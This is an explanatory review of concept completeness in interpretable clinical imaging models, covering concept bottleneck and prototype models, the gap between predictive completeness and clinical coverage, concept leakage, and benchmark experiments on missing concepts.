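# Concept Completeness in Clinical AI Models: Whether Learned Concepts Cover What Clinicians Look For

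## Concept and prototype models, and two meanings of completeness

In clinical artificial intelligence, concept completeness is how fully the findings a model uses cover the features clinicians look for when they diagnose a disease. It applies to models that researchers design to be inspectable. An ordinary deep network takes in an X-ray and returns a probability of disease, with no intermediate step that a doctor could check. A concept-based model first scores findings that have clinical names, such as "pleural effusion", and then uses those scores to make a diagnosis. A prototype-based model compares the image with small patches from earlier patients' images. In both designs, a clinician can look at the intermediate step and disagree with it.

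Interest in such models has grown quickly, much of it in medical imaging. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 papers on medical imaging models with built-in explanations. But a middle step that a doctor can read may still be a poor one. It may include findings that have nothing to do with the disease or omit findings that matter, or the model may use a finding in a way that its name doesn't suggest. A model can have any one of these faults without the others.

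### From a mammogram to a diagnosis

Radiologists describe masses on mammograms with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard vocabulary of findings. Its terms for masses cover shape, margin and density. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) explains that a round or oval mass with a circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin and low density is probably benign. An irregular, dense mass with a spiculated margin (fine lines radiating from it) is suspicious for cancer.

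A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes a diagnosis with two functions. The first, g, is usually a deep network that turns the image x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x). The second, f, turns those scores into the diagnosis, y = f(c). The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only the scores, and nothing else from the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form.

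As an invented example, suppose g gives the mass 0.9 for "irregular shape", 0.8 for "spiculated margin" and 0.1 for "circumscribed margin". In the simplest case, f multiplies each score by a weight, say 1.2, 2.0 and −1.5, and adds the products to a constant, say −1.0, which gives 1.53. The logistic function converts this sum to a probability of malignancy of about 82%. If a radiologist reviews the film, decides that the "spicules" are overlapping normal tissue and sets that score to zero, the sum falls to −0.07 and the probability to about 48%. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and it is the main practical attraction of the design.

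*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) describes a real model of this kind. The network scores each mass on 18 descriptors of shape, margin and breast density, then combines the scores using a single layer of weights. Each weight starts as the difference in the log-odds of malignancy between lesions with and without the descriptor, calculated from data, and training then adjusts it.

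To learn g, a developer normally needs images on which annotators have marked the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared fitting the two functions separately, one after the other, and jointly. Joint training can change what the scores mean, because it allows g to shift a concept's score away from how the annotators used the concept if the shift improves the diagnosis.

A prototype model doesn't start with a list of concept names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard architecture, ProtoPNet, on photographs of birds. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to mammograms, and this version is a good example because it has few parts.

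The network divides the area around a mass into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch by 512 numbers. Each of the model's 11 prototypes is also a set of 512 numbers. The model computes the distance d between each patch and each prototype and converts it into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is larger for closer matches. The model then averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype, which gives 11 scores. A layer of weights combines these scores into three totals, for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated margins, and a last layer converts the totals into a probability of malignancy.

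During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The model can therefore show a patch from an earlier mammogram next to a new mammogram and mark the area of the new one that resembles the patch.

Hou and colleagues point out that a patch can match because of its colour, texture or shape, and the display doesn't show the viewer which. In Barnett and colleagues' model, each prototype belongs to a named margin type. In the original architecture, it belongs only to a final class, which in medicine would be "benign" or "malignant", so someone has to decide from the patches what feature they depict. Patches can also be too large to make that feature clear. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *FPN-IAIA-BL*, observed that earlier prototype models use large portions of an image when only a small part is relevant. When Barnett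 and colleagues first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms unchanged, it classified margins accurately but used medically irrelevant regions to do so. They had to add a penalty for matches outside the areas a radiologist had marked.

### Where concept sets come from

The developer of a concept model has to choose the concepts and then make the model recognise them. In *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call these jobs concept semantics and concept grounding, and note that earlier work often conflated them. The difference matters for completeness because a model may be unable to detect a finding that is on its list of concepts.

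The oldest source of concepts is a clinician's list. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays and 10 findings that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses a fixed set of 11 concepts.

Where a specialty has a lexicon, developers can take their list of concepts from it, as Ma and Gilhuijs did, but they seldom adopt it in full. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024) starts from the BI-RADS terms for masses but reduces each property to two values, one suggesting a benign lesion and one suggesting cancer, so two suspicious margin types that a radiologist would distinguish share a single concept.

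Written radiology reports are another source, and hospitals already hold them in large numbers. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) uses them for CT scans.

Developers can also have a language model write the list. In the usual procedure, as Hou and colleagues describe it, a large language model proposes textual descriptions for each diagnosis, a filter removes some of them, and a second model trained on pairs of images and captions scores how well each remaining description fits a given image. No clinician has to annotate anything, but Hou and colleagues warn that the list may contain invented or clinically inappropriate concepts. One variant they cover draws its concepts from medical textbooks instead. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, add that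 generated lists can leave out clinically important features. In their tests on breast ultrasound, a model of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.85 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human annotations. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The gap can't be attributed to the list alone, because the two models also differ in how they learn to detect the concepts on it.

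For the last source, researchers look for patterns inside an already trained network and then name them, instead of naming findings first and teaching a model to detect them. The current tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Because only a few features are active for any one image, each feature often corresponds to one recognisable thing. A person or a language model can try to name it from the images that activate it most.

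*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to two image networks, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. A language model that accepts images named the 100 most coherent features of each network. In a second run, the same model picked the right name out of five for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other. No clinician checked the names, and Wesp and colleagues list expert evaluation as a next step. Their image collection also excludes pathological cases, so the features concern anatomy, scan type and similar properties. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary of thousands of features includes any signs of disease.

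### Two meanings of "complete"

Papers on concept models use "complete" in two easily confused senses, predictive completeness and clinical coverage. A concept bottleneck model works without loss only if, as Knab and colleagues put it, the concepts capture all the information about the label that is present in the input. Predictive completeness measures how close a model comes to this, as the share of a full model's above-chance accuracy that one can recover from the concept scores alone. Clinical coverage is the share of the features on an expert reference list that the model's concepts or prototypes represent. Only clinical coverage requires a clinician's list, and a researcher can measure it without considering accuracy.

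A model can have high predictive completeness but low coverage. Suppose that nearly all the spiculated masses in a hospital's archive are irregular in shape, and nearly all the irregular ones are spiculated. A model that scores only the margin would then lose almost no accuracy by ignoring shape, and the omission would matter only for the few patients whose mass is irregular but not spiculated. Wesp and colleagues found that ten features from one of their networks recovered 87.8% of the AUROC that the full representation reached on anatomical classification. Because chance performance is an AUROC of 0.5, the recovered share of above-chance performance is lower, roughly 73% by their figures, but that is still a lot for ten features that nobody chose for their clinical meaning.

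Conversely, a list of concepts may contain every finding in the textbook, but the scores may be too poor to support a diagnosis, or the diagnosis may depend on something not in the textbook.

The two senses of completeness seem to agree for the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues. Their 10 concepts predicted the severity of osteoarthritis with a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than the 0.441 of a network without a bottleneck. But radiologists assign the severity grade by looking at those same findings, so the label is nearly a summary of the concepts and we should expect them to predict it. In Barnett and colleagues' breast cancer data, the pathologist's examination of tissue decides whether a mass is malignant, and the radiologist's vocabulary may not cover everything in the image that bears on the answer. A good result on knee X-rays is therefore weak evidence that a list of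 concepts will predict malignancy as well. Leakage can also inflate predictive completeness, whatever the list contains, when a concept's score carries information about the diagnosis that is not part of the concept's meaning.

### Coverage, relevance and the reference list

Completeness in the clinical sense involves two quantities, relevance and coverage. Suppose experts list 10 findings that matter for a disease, and a model has 8 concepts, 6 of which match findings on the list. Relevance is the share of the model's concepts that experts link to the disease, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Coverage is the share of the experts' findings that the model has, here 6 of 10, or 60%. If the developer deletes the two concepts that match nothing, relevance rises to 100%, but coverage stays at 60% because four findings are still missing. If the developer instead keeps those two concepts and adds the four missing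 findings, coverage reaches 100% and relevance rises to 10 of 12, or about 83%.

A clinician who reviews the concepts a model displays is judging their relevance. Four missing findings are much harder to notice than two odd ones on the screen, unless the clinician has a full list of the findings to look for.

*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the relevance and coverage of prototypes. A prototype is relevant if at least one of its best-matching patches falls on an abnormality that annotators have marked. Coverage is the number of different lexicon categories among the relevant prototypes, divided by the number of categories in the lexicon. Because coverage counts categories rather than prototypes, duplicates don't inflate it. For example, if all 11 prototypes in Barnett and colleagues' model depict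 the margin types they belong to, the model's relevance is 11 out of 11. But those prototypes represent only three of the five margin types found among masses in the original data, so its coverage of margins is 3 out of 5.

Measured against the whole BI-RADS vocabulary for masses, with shape and density included, the same model would score lower still. Coverage is always coverage of some list, and a figure without the list behind it means very little. (The term itself needs some care. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "concept coverage" for the degree to which the parts of a network that respond to a concept sit together in one group, which involves no expert list.)

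Researchers use three kinds of reference list. One is the lexicon, which is public and stable, so two teams that use it can compare their results. But it contains only what a profession has agreed to standardise. Harmanani and colleagues note that a radiologist's level of concern about a lesion may rest on subtle cues even when each individual feature looks benign, and a lexicon has no entries for such cues.

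Radiology reports on real patients include details that no lexicon covers, but they also omit much of what the doctors saw. The appendix to *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) reports that in breast screening, the most common descriptor for a mass was just "mass", with no shape or margin, and that calcifications were likewise most often recorded without further description. Many radiologists deliberately give few details at screening to keep their options open for the follow-up examination. Such reports would provide little to compare a model's margin scores with, and would make a model that ignored margins look better than it should.

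An expert list written for a task can be as specific as the task demands, but it depends on which experts the researchers ask, and they often ask very few. A single radiologist labelled the shapes and margins in Barnett and colleagues' data, although they acknowledge that agreement between readers in the field is relatively low. Using the same list to supply a model's concepts and to judge them creates another problem. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* reports what share of the true concepts in each film appears among a model's top-ranked ones. This is a fair test of ranking, but the full concept space has 11 members, so findings outside it can never be counted as missed.

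### Four ways a finding can be absent

A finding may be absent because the model has no concept or prototype for it. Barnett and colleagues left out 41 masses with microlobulated margins because there were too few to learn from, and 579 with obscured margins because an obscured margin is a weak indicator of malignancy and usually leads to more imaging. Both reasons are defensible, but the two groups make up 620 of the 1,136 masses. The finished model divides its probability among the three margin types it has, so it would classify an obscured mass as some mixture of circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated, and the output would not show that the correct type was missing. Comparing the model's concepts or prototypes with a reference list is enough to find this kind of gap.

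That comparison misses a finding that is listed but not detected. Ma and Gilhuijs tested Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms paired with their reports, by giving it text prompts for the lexicon's descriptors and no annotated examples. Every descriptor was on the list, but the average AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. They also trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model with concept annotations for between none and a fifth of the patients. Averaged over those settings, it detected the descriptors of masses with an AUROC of 0.585 but diagnosed malignancy with an AUROC of 0.819. Good diagnostic accuracy therefore does not show that a model reliably detects the findings it names. Their own method raised the AUROC for concept detection to 0.716 and left diagnostic performance about the same. These are averages over descriptors, and Ma and Gilhuijs caution that rare concepts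 may remain unreliable even when the average improves.

Some models detect a finding but don't use it to make the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues describe the extreme case, a network that predicts the concepts and the diagnosis in parallel from the same image. The concept scores may be excellent, but changing one does not change the diagnosis. Harmanani and colleagues use this design in their breast cancer system, where a separate language model then writes an explanation from the predicted diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the BI-RADS guideline. If a radiologist corrected the score for spiculation, the explanation would change but the predicted probability of cancer would not. One reason to use this design is that it performed better in their ultrasound comparison, with an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.920 when the diagnosis was predicted from the concepts.

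Intervening on a concept is the way to test whether a model uses it, although the results need some interpretation. Ma and Gilhuijs replaced their model's wrong concept predictions with the correct labels and left everything else unchanged. The diagnostic AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules and from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses. The small gain for masses could mean that the corrected descriptors had little influence on the diagnosis, that they add little information about malignancy once the other descriptors are known, or that the uncorrected scores already contained diagnostic information of their own.

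Finally, an image may show a feature that no expert has ever named. A reference list can't include such a feature, so a model with 100% coverage of the list may still miss it. Some developers deliberately add a side channel that lets this information reach the diagnosis without passing through the named concepts, which helps accuracy but gives the clinician nothing to read. Others search for the unnamed features. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on about 1.2 million mammogram patches, and ranks the features by how much each contributes to predicted cancer risk. A highly ranked feature could be a sign that radiologists have overlooked or a quirk of the scanner. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, found that some features in Mammo-CLIP coincided with the masses and calcifications that annotators had outlined, while others reflected confounding factors.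 Checking for overlap with outlined regions is useful, but it works only for findings that someone has already named.

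## Theory and controlled experiments on missing concepts

Comparing a model's concepts with an expert list takes an expert list, and for many tasks nobody has written one. A developer can still ask how much of the diagnosis the available concepts account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned that question into a score, which gives predictive completeness its exact form:

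completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores alone − chance accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy)

The score is 0 if the concepts do no better than guessing and 1 if they recover everything the full model achieves.

Yeh and colleagues designed the completeness score for an already trained network. They cut the network at an inner layer and treat each concept as a direction in that layer's activity, so an image patch scores highly on a concept if the activity it produces points in that direction. A small helper network rebuilds the layer's activity from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network turns the rebuilt activity into an answer. The accuracy of those answers goes into the score's numerator. The definition calls for the best possible helper, but in practice they trained one with two layers and 500 hidden units. A badly trained helper would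 make the concepts look less complete than they are. For a CBM, one only needs to fit a predictor to the concept scores and compare it with a network that receives the whole image.

The concepts capture everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis if, given the concepts c, the image x and the diagnosis y are statistically independent. *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) states the requirement this way. Mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, quantifies any shortfall. This version of the requirement is stricter than the accuracy score. For example, a finding that raises a patient's risk from 60% to 90% carries information, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of a model that answers "yes" above 50%,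 because the model gives the same answer either way.

Neither version of the score counts concepts. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example in which each of several concepts is present in half of all cases, independently of the others, and the label is positive whenever an odd number of them are present. A model that lacks any one of them does no better than chance, so a list of nine out of ten such concepts has 90% coverage and a completeness of 0. Diseases seldom work like that. More often, any one of several findings is enough for the diagnosis, and the score then overstates coverage.

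### A disease with two signs

Suppose finding S occurs in 40% of patients, finding M occurs independently in 20%, and a patient has the disease if either is present. A developer builds a model whose only concept is S.

| Findings | Share of patients | Disease | Answer of the S-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and M | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| S only | 32% | Yes | Yes |
| M only | 12% | Yes | No |
| Neither | 48% | No | No |

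The model is wrong only about the 12% of patients who have M alone, so its accuracy is 88%. If the full model is perfect and chance is 50%, completeness is (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. But 52% of the patients have the disease, and the model misses 23% of them (12 of every 52).

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that gives the same accuracy without training anything, for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer. If disease is coded as +1 and health as −1, the average code is 1 among patients with S and −0.6 among patients without it. Weighting the absolute values of these averages by group size gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Accuracy is one half plus half of that sum, again 0.88. The loss comes from the patients without S, because some are sick and some are healthy, and the concept can't separate them.

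The baseline is usually chosen with too little care. If a disease affects 5% of patients, a model with no concepts at all can call everyone healthy and be right 95% of the time. With a coin flip as the baseline, its completeness would be 0.90. Yeh and colleagues subtract chance so that the lowest possible score is 0, and for an uncommon disease that requires using the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. This makes little difference in the two-sign example, because the more common answer is right 52% of the time and completeness becomes 0.75.

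If M occurs in 1% of patients instead of 20%, the S-only model is wrong about 0.6% of patients, so its accuracy is 99.4% and its completeness is about 0.99. Coverage is still one finding out of two, and the model still classifies every patient who has only M as healthy. The information-theoretic measure is a little more sensitive. S leaves out about 43% of the information needed to determine the diagnosis when M occurs in 20% of patients, and about 5% when M occurs in 1%, but a developer would probably accept 5% as well. Both measures average over patients, so a finding that decides the diagnosis for very few of them has little effect on either.

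The completeness score can also fail to reveal a missing finding because its denominator depends on the full network's performance. If the full network was trained on too few cases of M to learn to detect it, it also reaches 88% in the first version of the example, and the S-only model then has a completeness of 1 even though both models miss M.

### When a named score carries an unnamed finding

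These calculations assume that the score for S depends only on S. But a CBM's scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and training can use the intermediate values to encode information about M in the score for S, which is called leakage. Suppose the score for S is 0.9 when S is present, 0.1 when both findings are absent and 0.3 when only M is present. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the score identifies S perfectly. But the second part of the model can diagnose disease whenever the score is above 0.2 and reach 100% accuracy. Completeness is then 1, even though M is not in the model's list of concepts.

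The model's designers intended clinicians to correct its concept scores, but accurate corrections can cause misdiagnoses. When a radiologist sees a score of 0.3 for S in a patient who has only M, confirms that S is absent and sets the score to 0, the model's diagnosis changes from correct to wrong. If radiologists corrected S in every patient, accuracy would fall back to 88%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept describes. During training, the model may encode signs of spread in its score for grade. If it does, a pathologist who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

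Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues described the problem in 2021, soon after CBMs took their present form, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez followed in 2022 with *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. One remedy from that period is the hard CBM, which rounds each score to 0 or 1 before making the diagnosis. In the example, 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, which removes the leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the general goal in terms from information theory: a score should be sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal, meaning it keeps nothing else. Rounding brings scores closer to minimal, but it doesn't add M to the list. A hard CBM in the example is therefore 88% accurate, and a developer who judges models by accuracy has a reason to prefer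 the leaky one.

Parisini and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation much like the two-sign example, except that both findings are on the list. The model learns two concepts, and the label is positive if either is present. In the hard CBM, the scores for the first concept cluster near 0 and 1, as they should. In a jointly trained model with a moderate penalty for wrong concept scores, the scores split into further groups according to the second concept and the label. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the first concept's scores are distributed more like the label than like the concept. Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage: an incomplete list of concepts, concept representations with too much capacity, a poorly chosen final predictor and too little training on the concept labels. So leakage doesn't prove that a concept is missing, but a missing concept strongly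 encourages leakage during training.

### Measuring leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can predict concepts accurately and still leak other information through its concept scores. It gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so the usual results don't reveal it. The earlier test restricted a model to concepts known to be irrelevant to the label and measured how accurate it remained. The 2025 paper extends this to the whole list of concepts. It sorts them from least to most correlated with the label and compares, along that order, how well the learned scores and the true concept values predict the label. Wherever the learned scores predict it better, they must contain information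 that the true values don't.

The other recent measures use mutual information directly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where a concept's score carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. In the two-sign example, finding S carries 0.57 bits of information about the disease and the leaky score carries 1.00. The difference of 0.43 bits is exactly what M would have added if it had been on the list.

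Parisini and colleagues compute two such scores, one for information about the label and one for information about other concepts on the list. They report that these scores strongly predict how models differ once people start correcting concepts, and that they outperform earlier measures. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. It tracks leakage well in synthetic data, but the numbers of features and concepts strongly affect the leakage, and the result also depends on which classifier estimates the information. They leave tests on real datasets to future work.

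These tools compare learned scores with true concept values, so they need reliable annotations for the concepts the model has. They also can't identify what leaked. From a result of 0.43 bits, a developer could conclude that the score for S contains something other than S, but it would still take a person who knows the disease to identify it as M.

### Robots with an unlisted foot shape

Researchers who remove a concept from real medical data can't be sure what else is missing. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models in *Measuring What Matters* and found that the field relies on a handful of datasets whose faults are hard to measure. For example, CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings, leaves a finding blank if the radiology report did not mention it. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built a task whose rules they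 wrote themselves.

The task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The 7,680 different robots vary in nine body parts. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points towards "Glorp", pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. The total, rather than any single part, determines the probability that the robot is a Glorp. A model that used every part could reach 99% accuracy.

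The robots' feet come in ten visible subtypes, five pointy and five flat. One list of concepts, which the paper calls "oracle", has seven entries, including "pointy or flat". The other list imitates what annotators would write down after seeing a limited sample. The training pictures contain only six of the ten subtypes, so the annotators' list has a separate concept for each of those six and none for pointy versus flat. The test pictures contain all ten subtypes in equal numbers, so for 40% of the test robots every foot concept is correctly "absent", and the model has no way to represent whether the feet are pointy.

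Skirzyński and colleagues trained a standard CBM and three variants that pass extra information from the image to the prediction. They simulated a perfect expert who corrects concepts wherever a correction has a reasonable chance of changing the answer. An ordinary deep network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, before any correction and with every concept open to correction.

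| Model | General foot shape on the list | Only the six seen subtypes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM (ECBM) | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% |

With corrections, every concept model outperforms the ordinary network if the concept list includes foot shape. If foot shape is missing, none does, although the CEM matches the network at 88.1% when the expert may correct up to three concepts.

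The standard CBM loses accuracy mostly on robots with unfamiliar feet. With every concept corrected, it classifies 92% of test robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. With foot shape on the concept list, the figures are 93% and 91%. The scoring rule implies that a model with no information on foot shape or elbows can't exceed about 77% on robots with unfamiliar feet. The CBM was therefore already doing as well as its concepts allowed, and a better detector or a more diligent expert would not have helped.

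Elbows are a second missing concept. They affect the label, but the designers left them out of both lists, including the "oracle" set. By the same arithmetic, that omission lowers the best possible accuracy from 99% to about 93%, so most of the errors that remain after correction in the better condition come from leaving out elbows, which have one of the smallest weights in the rule.

The corrected six-subtype list has a predictive completeness of about 0.94, with 50% as chance and the ordinary network as the full model. A developer who saw only that score would probably not suspect that the most heavily weighted feature was missing for two robots in five.

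### Why the extra information did not fill the gap

The three variants could in principle have made up for the missing concept, because their predictions use more information from the image than a list of yes-or-no values would provide. They fell short for different reasons.

For each concept, a CEM computes two strings of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes the final predictor a blend of the two, weighted by how probable the concept is. Since both strings come from the image, they can contain much more than the concept, and Parisini and colleagues found that this extra information is the main source of the CEM's accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether it included foot shape by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat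 with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar feet and tested on unfamiliar ones had an accuracy of between 30% and 90%, depending on the run. So the CEM's numbers did contain the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a different form from the one the final predictor had learned to use. Before any correction, the CEM in those runs correctly classified 90% to 91% of robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% of the rest.

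ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution computed from the image. When an expert corrects a concept, the model replaces that representation with a fixed one for "present" or "absent". At the benchmark's low resolution, the model can't detect knees, and its two fixed representations for knees are nearly identical. Correcting "knees" therefore removes any image information the old representation held and adds almost no information. With the six-subtype list, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3% when the expert could correct up to three concepts, and returned to 86.1% only when the expert could correct all of them.

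The ECBM uses a single encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the model without the concept task, its accuracy before correction rose by 8 points, because learning an incomplete list of concepts had made the encoding worse for diagnosis.

They also computed Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores on one run. The CEM and ProbCBM leaked about twice as much information about the label as the standard CBM (0.098 and 0.108, against 0.052) but still failed to replace the missing concept. The ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts from the image without using its concepts until someone corrects one. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that a prediction depends on the named concepts.

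### Corrections that make a model worse

Some of the benchmark's other experiments test the imperfect concept lists that developers use in practice. They use a label-free CBM instead of the standard CBM. It gets its concept labels from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, rather than from people. When a language model wrote the concept list, correcting the label-free CBM's concepts to their true values lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. With the six-subtype list, the same correction lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

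To find out why, the experimenters repeated the corrections using the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, so no concept changed in a way a clinician would recognise. On the robots that received corrections, the model with the machine-written list still lost 7.8 percentage points, the same as when the corrections used the true values. Its predictions had depended on small differences in the scores, like the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 in the two-sign example.

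The same thing happened with real images of skin lesions in Derm7pt, a dataset with seven dermoscopic concepts annotated by clinicians. A CBM trained on the clinicians' labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8% when the experimenters corrected every concept. A CBM with automatic labels started slightly higher, at 69.7%, but fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8% after all of them. Comparing the two models only before correction would therefore have favored the worse one for a clinic where doctors are meant to intervene.

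Deleting a concept that a model detects badly can do similar harm. In an experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, the detector only guessed at knees, and setting the weight for knees to zero improved accuracy before correction. But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting, so the benefit of correcting every concept shrank from about 8 points to 1 or 2. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert recovered 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections and the language model 11%, because the language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees.

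### From robots to patients

Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to apply to a real task when that task shares the mechanism that produced the finding. They warn that accuracies on the benchmark may be higher than those achievable on real data, and that a good benchmark result is not evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

On that reading, the most secure result is the simplest one, that correcting a listed concept cannot supply information about an unlisted one. This holds for mammograms as well as cartoons. The mechanism behind the CEM's failure also seems likely to occur in medicine, where a final predictor fitted to common presentations may be unable to use signs of an uncommon one, even when the network has encoded them.

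The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in clinical models. The experimenters chose the 40% share of unfamiliar feet, and nobody knows the corresponding share for lung disease or breast cancer. A robot's feet are also independent of its other parts, so the other parts on the list give no information about them. Clinical findings tend to occur together, so the average loss from a missing one may be smaller. The robots also have a true list of relevant parts, and an expert can check each listed part by looking, whereas radiologists disagree about findings and no one has a complete rule for what makes a mass malignant.

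### An unnamed route for what the list lacks

A developer who knows that the concept list is incomplete can add a side channel. Marcinkevičs and colleagues did this for ultrasound scans of children with suspected appendicitis. Their data include 1,709 images from 579 patients at one hospital in Regensburg, Germany, with one to 15 images per patient. The concepts are nine findings that a physician confirmed can be detected on ultrasound, including a visible appendix, free fluid in the abdomen, inflamed surrounding tissue and a thickened bowel wall.

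The model combines the features of all of a patient's images, since one view may show what another doesn't, and predicts the nine concepts. A parallel branch produces a second set of numbers, z, which has no labels. The final predictor receives both the concept scores and z. The developers train the concept branch first and freeze it, so that training z can't distort the concept scores. They then train z to improve the diagnosis while an opposing network tries to reconstruct the concepts from it, and they penalise z when the reconstruction succeeds. This makes z less likely to duplicate the named findings and leaves it to represent information they lack.

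The experiment used synthetic data with 30 true concepts and gave the models 3, 5, 15 or 28 of them. The version without a side channel became more accurate as the list grew, but approached an ordinary network's accuracy only when the list was nearly complete. The version with a side channel needed only five concepts to reach accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary network's. The two versions detected the concepts equally well.

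On the real scans, the extended model diagnosed appendicitis with an AUROC of 0.80, comparable to ordinary networks trained and tested on the same images. The test set was a tenth of the patients, or about 58 children, so small differences between models mean little. Concept detection was uneven. In one version with the side channel, the AUROC was 0.85 for whether the appendix was visible, 0.58 for free fluid and 0.45 for a thickened bowel wall, which is no better than guessing. Only 8% of the patients had a thickened wall, so the test set probably contained about five examples.

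The list of nine concepts lacks at least one relevant finding, the diameter of the appendix. The 345 children treated without surgery had no tissue for a pathologist to examine, so the researchers counted them as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm across and a clinical risk score was at least 4. Diameter therefore helped determine the label for 60% of the patients. The developers drew their concepts from findings recorded as categories, which may be why the list omits this measurement. The risk scores also use information from outside the scan, so no list of ultrasound findings could cover everything used to assign these labels.

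The side channel may well have learned to estimate the diameter, but it may equally have learned something of no medical value. Before training, the researchers used software to paint over the examiner's measurement marks and annotations in the original images. If traces had survived, the side channel could have used them as a shortcut. Penalising overlap with the nine concepts would not prevent this, because a shortcut needn't resemble any of them. Marcinkevičs and colleagues acknowledge that z need not identify the missing concepts.

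*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such bypasses as a form of leakage, and notes that forcing a prediction through the concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy. For a clinician, though, a bypass behaves differently from leakage within the concept scores. Suppose the two-sign model had a side channel that carried M. A radiologist could set S to "absent" in a patient with only M, and the diagnosis would remain correct because the correction wouldn't affect the channel. But the screen would then show a diagnosis of disease with no findings, and the radiologist would have to accept or reject it without being able to check the reason for it.

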